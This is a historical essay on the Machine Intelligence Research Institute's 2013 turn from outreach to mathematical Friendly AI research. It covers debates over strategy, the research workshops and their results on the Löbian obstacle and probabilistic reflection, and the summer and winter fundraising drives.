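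Muehlhauser called step 4 the most dubious and least explored part of the argument, and he was right. Steps 1 to 3 support strategy research, better forecasting and the spread of rationality just as well as they support mathematics, and he listed all three as possible rivals. The April post's reasons for preferring mathematics mostly concerned what MIRI could buy and what academics would find interesting. Those are good reasons for a small charity to choose one research programme over another, but they don't show that the programme is the best use of a donor's money. Muehlhauser offered the essay only as a sketch, but a month later he cited it to supporters in MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013), which also announced the summer matching challenge.

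Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who would build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky usually talked as if MIRI, or something like it, would do so. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI wouldn't have to, and the two had compromised on a mission statement under which it would build one "as necessary". Muehlhauser wrote on LessWrong that year that the most likely route to success probably did not involve MIRI building most of a Friendly AI itself. He wanted a body of published research to be ready when general AI came close. If general AI came surprisingly soon, he thought MIRI and its allies might have to try to build a Friendly AI anyway.

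### Wei Dai on neglected strategy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about AI strategy on LessWrong, was the site's most persistent critic of the new priorities. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), he had asked how such a team could avoid dangerous biases. Muehlhauser replied in the comments in September 2013, and the two were soon arguing about MIRI's plans.

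Wei Dai said MIRI was making a big push to popularise Friendly AI research but almost no effort to interest people in strategy. He thought the push might do more harm than good, because Friendly AI problems overlap with the problem of building general AI, and people who came for the mathematics could end up bringing dangerous AI closer. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that this was happening.

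Muehlhauser replied that "almost no efforts" was wrong. He had written a series on strategy, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, and interviewed experts. MIRI had for years paid Shulman to work mostly on strategy. Muehlhauser also expected technical work to answer strategic questions, such as how hard the problem was, how much of it outsiders could do, and which results were too dangerous to publish. When Wei Dai asked what MIRI had learned so far, Muehlhauser answered "Very little," because it hadn't been doing this for long.

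They also disagreed about how hard it was to buy strategy research. Wei Dai found it fairly easy to write down his own strategic ideas, and LessWrong readers liked them. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of these ideas without publishing them. Wei Dai saw that as a reason to do more strategy research. He thought that if the insiders wouldn't write, MIRI should encourage outsiders to redo the work in public, where others could check it.

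He also noticed that Muehlhauser had dismissed further exposition in the April post and then complained that insiders had left most of their analysis unwritten. Muehlhauser apologised for the confusion and edited the post to say that he meant exposition "of the kind we can easily purchase". He had tried many times to get the insiders' ideas onto paper, and he didn't think paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would make them write faster.

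Wei Dai had the stronger argument in this exchange. He also pointed out that winning academic interest is an advantage only if the interest does some good, and Muehlhauser put that question off until they could meet. Muehlhauser's best evidence, which he gave elsewhere on LessWrong, was Paul Christiano, a young researcher who became interested in AI risk through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's opinion, one of the most useful strategists in the field. He is a good example, but his case doesn't show how many people went from Friendly AI problems to building more capable AI.

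In February 2014, Muehlhauser moved closer to Wei Dai's position. Reviewing the year's strategic and expository research for MIRI, he concluded that exposition was usually worth more per hour than new strategic research, because so many finished ideas had yet to be explained. He also thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find enough new evidence to double the odds of one answer to an important strategic question.

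MIRI continued this work in 2013, publishing 16 expert interviews, 23 analysis posts and several papers. By Muehlhauser's estimates, a short post took 5 to 25 hours and an in-depth one 10 to 60, so all 23 took roughly 160 to 890 hours, less than half a year's work for one person. MIRI could have published more of these posts without giving up its workshops, though Muehlhauser, one of the few people able to write them, was also running the organisation.

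### The October conversation

On 27 October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a biophysicist there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was.

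Muehlhauser said he had preferred strategy to technical research until the start of the year. Steinhardt wasn't sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. He also thought that logical methods were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions used to test the system. Good behavior in 10,000 simulations doesn't guarantee that an AI will behave well on its first run in the real world, because the conditions have changed. A superintelligence that could rewrite itself would make this problem much worse.

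Amodei asked why using a vision system, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, should make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with such a component, provided its learning algorithm was well understood and it only formed beliefs about the world. He worried about opaque components that chose actions, especially changes to the AI itself.

They also disagreed about whether MIRI needed to state its problems so precisely. In the summary that MIRI (2014) published in January, Steinhardt and Amodei argued that a plain English description was enough, since academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky considered people who could do this a rare miracle, and thought MIRI had to solve half or even 80% of a problem before it could hand it to anyone else. If Steinhardt and Amodei were right, MIRI could have approached researchers with its philosophy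 problems too. In a follow-up conversation that MIRI (2014) also published, Steinhardt suggested starting from the damage that badly engineered autonomous systems can do. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, but some people weren't excited about it.

Karnofsky thought researchers would solve many of the hardest problems more easily later, with better AI tools. Yudkowsky answered that there might be too little time by then. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it was relatively easy to rally people behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard.

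Steinhardt raised another problem with the strategy, a trade-off between technical work and outreach. The more safety research someone has done, the later a developer can add the results to a system. Building safety in from the start takes less research, but someone has to persuade the developers to do it. Yudkowsky thought it was probably impossible to add Friendliness late, and he had never had much hope of handing MIRI's results to a careless project that was about to destroy the world. But Muehlhauser did not expect MIRI to build most of a Friendly AI. If Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were both right, MIRI's mathematics would help only other developers who already took safety seriously, and MIRI had just decided to spend less time persuading people.

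Steinhardt's bet on statistical methods has held up well, since the leading AI systems of 2026 learn statistically from huge amounts of data. Yudkowsky did better on transparency. Steinhardt and Amodei had expected that examining the internal state of a question-answering AI would not be too hard. Yudkowsky expected such programs to be opaque at first and only partly transparent later, which is a fair description of today's language models.

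### Was outreach worth so little?

In January 2014, Muehlhauser reviewed MIRI's 2013 outreach. He separated direct outreach, which presents MIRI's mission, from indirect outreach, which teaches ideas that prepare people for it. Direct outreach had done poorly. About 145 people heard talks at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, and he knew of no benefit beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. A talk to about 50 people at the Effective Altruism Summit brought in some donations, which he attributed to the audience already knowing the background.

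Indirect outreach had done better, mainly through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters. When someone donated or did useful research for the first time, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had found MIRI, and this story was now the most common answer. The evidence is rough, because he asked only people who had already done something useful, and far more people had read the story than had heard the talks. The story also cost MIRI money, since Yudkowsky stayed on its payroll while he wrote. Even so, its success suggests that the April argument was too broad. Oxford and Cambridge could take over the press interviews, but FHI was very unlikely to write Harry Potter fan fiction. Muehlhauser planned more indirect outreach for 2014 and less direct outreach.

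MIRI returned to direct outreach in 2024, through communications and policy work, and in December 2025 MIRI (2025) said it had "pivoted to raising an alarm" about the race to build superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had just become a bestseller. The 2026 budget allotted about $3.2 million to outreach and $2.3 million to research. The research budget included much of MIRI's work on governance, and only a small amount of technical alignment research continued. In 2026 MIRI launched a news channel, AI StopWatch. That autumn, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and AI company heads called for a possible slowdown, MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun.

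MIRI may still have been right to cut outreach in 2013. It mainly needed donors and researchers then, and its talks to strangers weren't finding them. By 2025 it wanted governments to halt a race already under way, and the public had heard of the danger. MIRI reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, though it thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. The argument from prestige looks weaker in hindsight, because Yudkowsky and Soares reached millions of people through interviews without the backing of an Oxford or Cambridge institute.

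## The 2013 workshops and what donors gave

MIRI held five research workshops in 2013. Muehlhauser wrote in his review of the year's Friendly AI research for MIRI that the workshops were meant to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to the open problems, and make progress on those problems.

The 2013 workshops were modelled on a trial week in November 2012, which Yudkowsky described on LessWrong in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Christiano arrived with an idea about probability and self-reference, and he and three others spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work. A day after the week was scheduled to end, they had a version that seemed like it might work.

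The 2013 workshops each opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. Seven visitors came only for the first day, and the rest stayed to work. MIRI began taking applications in June and had 227 by the end of the year, not counting junk. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had barely been in touch with about half of them before.

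The table combines Muehlhauser's review with the list in MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Topic | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012, Berkeley (trial) | 1 week | 4 | The Löbian obstacle | "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" |
| April 2013, Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12, five of them throughout | As many open problems as possible | A better reflection principle, a paper on cooperation between programs, progress on the Löbian obstacle |
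| July 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | The Löbian obstacle, probabilities for mathematical statements | A proof that one natural way of learning from examples goes wrong |
| September 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | More work on cooperation, new toy problems |
| November 2013, Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Self-reflective agents, probabilities for mathematical statements | Partial results that fed into December's |
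| December 2013, Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | Same as November | Seven short technical reports |

The April workshop was broad so that MIRI could quickly learn which problems were tractable and which people were good at them. The July workshop was narrower and made less progress per day. Muehlhauser had expected four to eight people at later workshops, but the last three each had more than eight. Wei Dai, who criticized Muehlhauser on strategy, attended the September workshop.

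### The Löbian obstacle

A hypothetical AI acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. It writes its proofs in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It is considering whether to build a faster successor that would also require a proof in T before acting.

The first AI can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is useful precisely when it finds proofs that the first AI hasn't found. Instead, the first AI has to argue in general terms that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal, and that whatever T proves is true, so the action will achieve the goal.

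Löb's theorem blocks the second step, "whatever T proves is true". For any statement φ, the theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

So unless T can prove φ, it can't show that a proof of φ would be reliable. If T could show this reliability for every statement, including 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that the new assumption doesn't contradict T, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The assumption that φ is false therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

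The first AI could get around this by giving its successor a weaker system. If T has an extra axiom saying that the proofs of some weaker system are reliable, an AI using T can trust a successor that uses the weaker one. But that successor needs a still weaker system for its own successor, so an AI that rewrites itself many times keeps losing mathematical strength. A December report by Fallenstein, listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), describes an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next consistent. The chain of successors need never end, although each system still can't prove its own consistency.

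The difficulty also arises outside MIRI's imaginary AI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent in the same way once an agent can reason about its own reasoning. Nik Weaver, a mathematician who attended the first day of one of the 2013 workshops, worked on the obstacle in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He suggested letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

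It is less clear that the obstacle matters for real AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. Stuart Armstrong, who attended the April workshop, noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would build trustworthy successors. Abram Demski, who attended the July workshop, sketched basic results of that kind with Hsia and Rapoport in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

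The April group also applied Löb's theorem to cooperation between programs. Suppose two programs must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other, and each can read the other's code. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise betrays it. Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The programs can therefore prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate", and by Löb's theorem it follows that there is such a proof.

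### A way around Tarski's theorem

The result from November 2012 concerns a related limit. Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it could also express "This sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. One standard response is to discuss truth only in a richer language. Another is to count some sentences as neither true nor false. In an excerpt printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Christiano and his co-authors objected that this leaves many ordinary sentences undefined, as well as the paradoxes.

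They used probabilities instead. Their function P gives every sentence a probability, and sentences can refer to P itself. P has to be coherent: it gives tautologies 1 and contradictions 0, and the probability of φ is the probability of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". Ideally, P would also be exactly right about itself. For all fractions *a* and *b*, that would mean:

*a* < P(φ) < *b* if and only if P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1

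No function P can do this. Let G be the sentence "The probability of G is less than 1." If P(G) is less than 1, P must assign probability 1 to that fact. But that fact is G itself, so P(G) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) is less than 1. Under the rule that claim must be true, which is again a contradiction.

The paper's reflection principle keeps only one direction:

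If *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1

Yudkowsky illustrated it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If P gives the sentence more than 30%, the sentence is false by P's own figures and should get 0, and if P gives it less, the sentence is true and should get 1. P must therefore give it exactly 30%. P then assigns probability 1 to that figure lying between 29.99% and 30.01%, but a 30% chance to its being slightly under 30% and a 70% chance to its being slightly over. This is consistent because the principle requires certainty only about ranges that extend a little way on both sides of the true figure.

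To show that such a P exists, the paper pairs each possible function with all the functions that describe it correctly. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one function is paired with itself, but the proof doesn't show how to calculate P. Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that P also can't be certain that it obeys the reflection principle in general, since that would bring back a contradiction. This is a problem for an AI that needs to trust a copy of itself.

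When MIRI (2013) described the result in March, nobody had yet explored whether it would help with Löb's theorem, and Yudkowsky told LessWrong that the obstacle remained. One reader there pointed out another problem. Suppose an agent can take either 5 points or a bet with a 90% chance of paying 10, which is worth 9 on average. If the agent is already certain that it will take the 5, the principle puts almost no limit on what it believes would happen if it took the bet. It can satisfy the principle, believe that it would probably lose the bet, and take the 5.

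*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later presented an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. The algorithm gives probabilities to all the statements in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. Three of the paper's five authors had attended workshops in 2013.

Participants in the July and December workshops also considered how evidence should change such probabilities. In *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, Fallenstein gave the example of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Finding another such pair should make the conjecture slightly more likely.

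The July result showed that this is harder than it looks. Some mathematical statements have the form "every number passes a test that a computer can carry out." Others, like the twin prime conjecture, have the form "for every number there is another that passes some test." Will Sawin and Demski proved that if a method raises the probability of any true statement of the first kind toward certainty as examples accumulate, and also meets some plausible conditions, it will eventually give very low probabilities to some short, true statements of the second kind.

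MIRI released the participants' write-up in *New report* (2014), seventeen months after the workshop. Participants in the December 2013 workshop had tried to avoid such delays by writing rough versions of their results during the workshop and in the days just after.

### How MIRI judged the year

Thirty-five researchers, nearly all under 30, attended at least one workshop in 2013. Fifteen had a PhD, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI needed more experienced people, who would know more of the existing mathematics and know how to get a paper through peer review.

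He thought MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000–2012 combined. By his own list, the earlier work came to only a few non-technical pieces, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He added that if unpublished work counted, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops made that year.

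The workshops introduced many people to the problems, but fewer of them went on to do independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. When he made the case for mathematics in April, he had argued that mathematicians could enjoy a well-stated problem without worrying about AI. One of his explanations for the shortfall weakens that case. Though he still thought outsiders could do much of the work, he now said that people who weren't thinking about Friendly AI could spend all day on closely related questions and produce nothing useful to it, and that the people who had contributed by far the most did have it in mind.

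The top researchers he wanted to work with complained most often that MIRI's work wasn't formal enough, or took too much effort to understand. Writing clearly took a lot of researchers' time, about two months for the paper on the Löbian obstacle. MIRI therefore had Yudkowsky explain problems quickly on Facebook, so that others could rewrite his posts for LessWrong. One reader questioned the choice of Facebook.

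MIRI had also planned to measure its progress and run systematic experiments, but mostly didn't. In his operations review for MIRI, Muehlhauser blamed this mainly on a lack of executive time. He and his deputy had spent much of the year on tasks like payroll and setting up a new office, and he had run the logistics at some workshops himself. He had also failed to set deadlines, partly because working out how to measure progress felt too abstract for a deadline, which he admitted was a poor reason. His verdict on the workshops therefore rested largely on his own impressions.

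The clearest success was in hiring. At the end of 2013, almost a year after the turn to research, MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Early in 2014 it hired two workshop participants, Fallenstein and Soares. Soares had been working at Google and had prepared for the December workshop with textbooks from MIRI's recommended course list. In his walkthrough he admitted that he didn't yet know enough topology to follow the main proof. According to MIRI (2014), he and Fallenstein wrote or co-wrote four papers and reports between March and the summer. Soares became executive director in June 2015. By 2016 MIRI's workshop lists showed three more 2013 participants as staff: Andrew Critch, Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor.

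### The summer and winter drives

In the summer drive, which ran to 15 August 2013, Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev offered to match up to $200,000 in donations. MIRI (2013) told donors that it had moved from movement-building to research and had already produced "six major new research papers". Four were on Friendly AI. The other two were a survey of other people's proposals and a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, which Muehlhauser later classed as strategy. MIRI was more cautious about hiring than in the previous winter's appeal, and said it would take several years to recruit enough mathematicians for a Friendly AI team.

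The drive reached its goal "right down to the wire" (MIRI, 2013) and raised $400,000 including matching funds, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser.

One donor had thought about giving for months and said the deadline finally forced a decision. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1*, the donor named Karnofsky's 2012 critique as one of the main reasons for trusting MIRI. The donor had found several of Karnofsky's objections plainly wrong, and then saw Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reject them for similar reasons.

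Thiel was the only backer of the winter drive, which MIRI (2013) announced with a deadline of 15 January 2014. He matched ordinary gifts one to one and gave three dollars for every dollar from "new large donors", who had previously given less than $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. He would give at most $250,000 in total.

With all gifts matched one to one, donors would have to give $250,000 to reach the cap, and MIRI would receive $500,000. At three to one, $83,333 would be enough, but MIRI would receive only $333,333. If ten new donors gave $5,000 each, Thiel would add $150,000 and could still match $100,000 in ordinary gifts, for a total of $400,000. The higher rate made the cap easier to reach but reduced the total raised at that point. It made sense mainly for finding new large donors who might give again.

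The drive reached its goal about three weeks early. One LessWrong reader described their $5,000 gift as borrowed from future donations, so some of the money would probably have come later anyway. Thiel might well have given his share without the drive, since he had given the same sum in the year before Karnofsky's 2011 interview.

MIRI listed hiring Friendly AI researchers first among its uses for the winter money, followed by more workshops. It had held three workshops since the summer drive began, but none of the four new papers in the appeal was about the mathematics of Friendly AI. The appeal came before the December workshop, so it could not include that workshop's seven reports. Even so, one longtime donor who gave $10,000 was happier with MIRI than ever and praised the workshops' "fantastic results".

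### Where the money came from

MIRI received $1.57 million in donations from March 2013 to February 2014, plus another $89,000 in kind, according to Muehlhauser's fundraising review. The largest gift was $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP from Jed McCaleb, a co-founder of the company behind it. Thiel gave $250,000, Tallinn gave $100,000, and other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. The remaining $5,000 came mostly through a branded credit card. McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn together provided 56% of the money. Thiel's share was about 16%, compared with at least 36% according to the 2011 interview.

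McCaleb's gift was hard to value because the price of XRP moved so much. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of the XRP for $227,000, so the gift was likely to bring in more than $525,000.

Without McCaleb's gift, donations would have grown from roughly $900,000 the year before to about $1.05 million, an increase of about 16% instead of the 75% that MIRI reported. If the 75% included gifts in kind, growth without McCaleb's gift would have been about 20%. These are rough estimates from rounded totals, not MIRI's own figures, but they suggest that one donor accounted for most of the increase.

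Muehlhauser warned that 2012 and 2013 were hard to compare. Some of the 2012 donations had been for CFAR, so support for MIRI's other work may have grown faster than the totals show. But the end of Summit ticket sales may have raised donations in 2013.

MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they gave. Of the roughly 35 who replied, nearly all mentioned the importance of its mission, and about half mentioned the new focus on technical research and its results. The turn to mathematics therefore appealed to many of the larger donors, though the survey left out people who had stopped giving.

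But 21 of them had first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or the earlier blog Overcoming Bias, and another four through his Harry Potter story. MIRI was raising money for mathematics largely from people who had found it through his popular writing. Muehlhauser reported that it was still very difficult to win donors who hadn't already spent a long time with ideas like effective altruism, rationality or AI risk. He planned to keep looking for donors in those communities, and to send most new contacts there before asking them for money.
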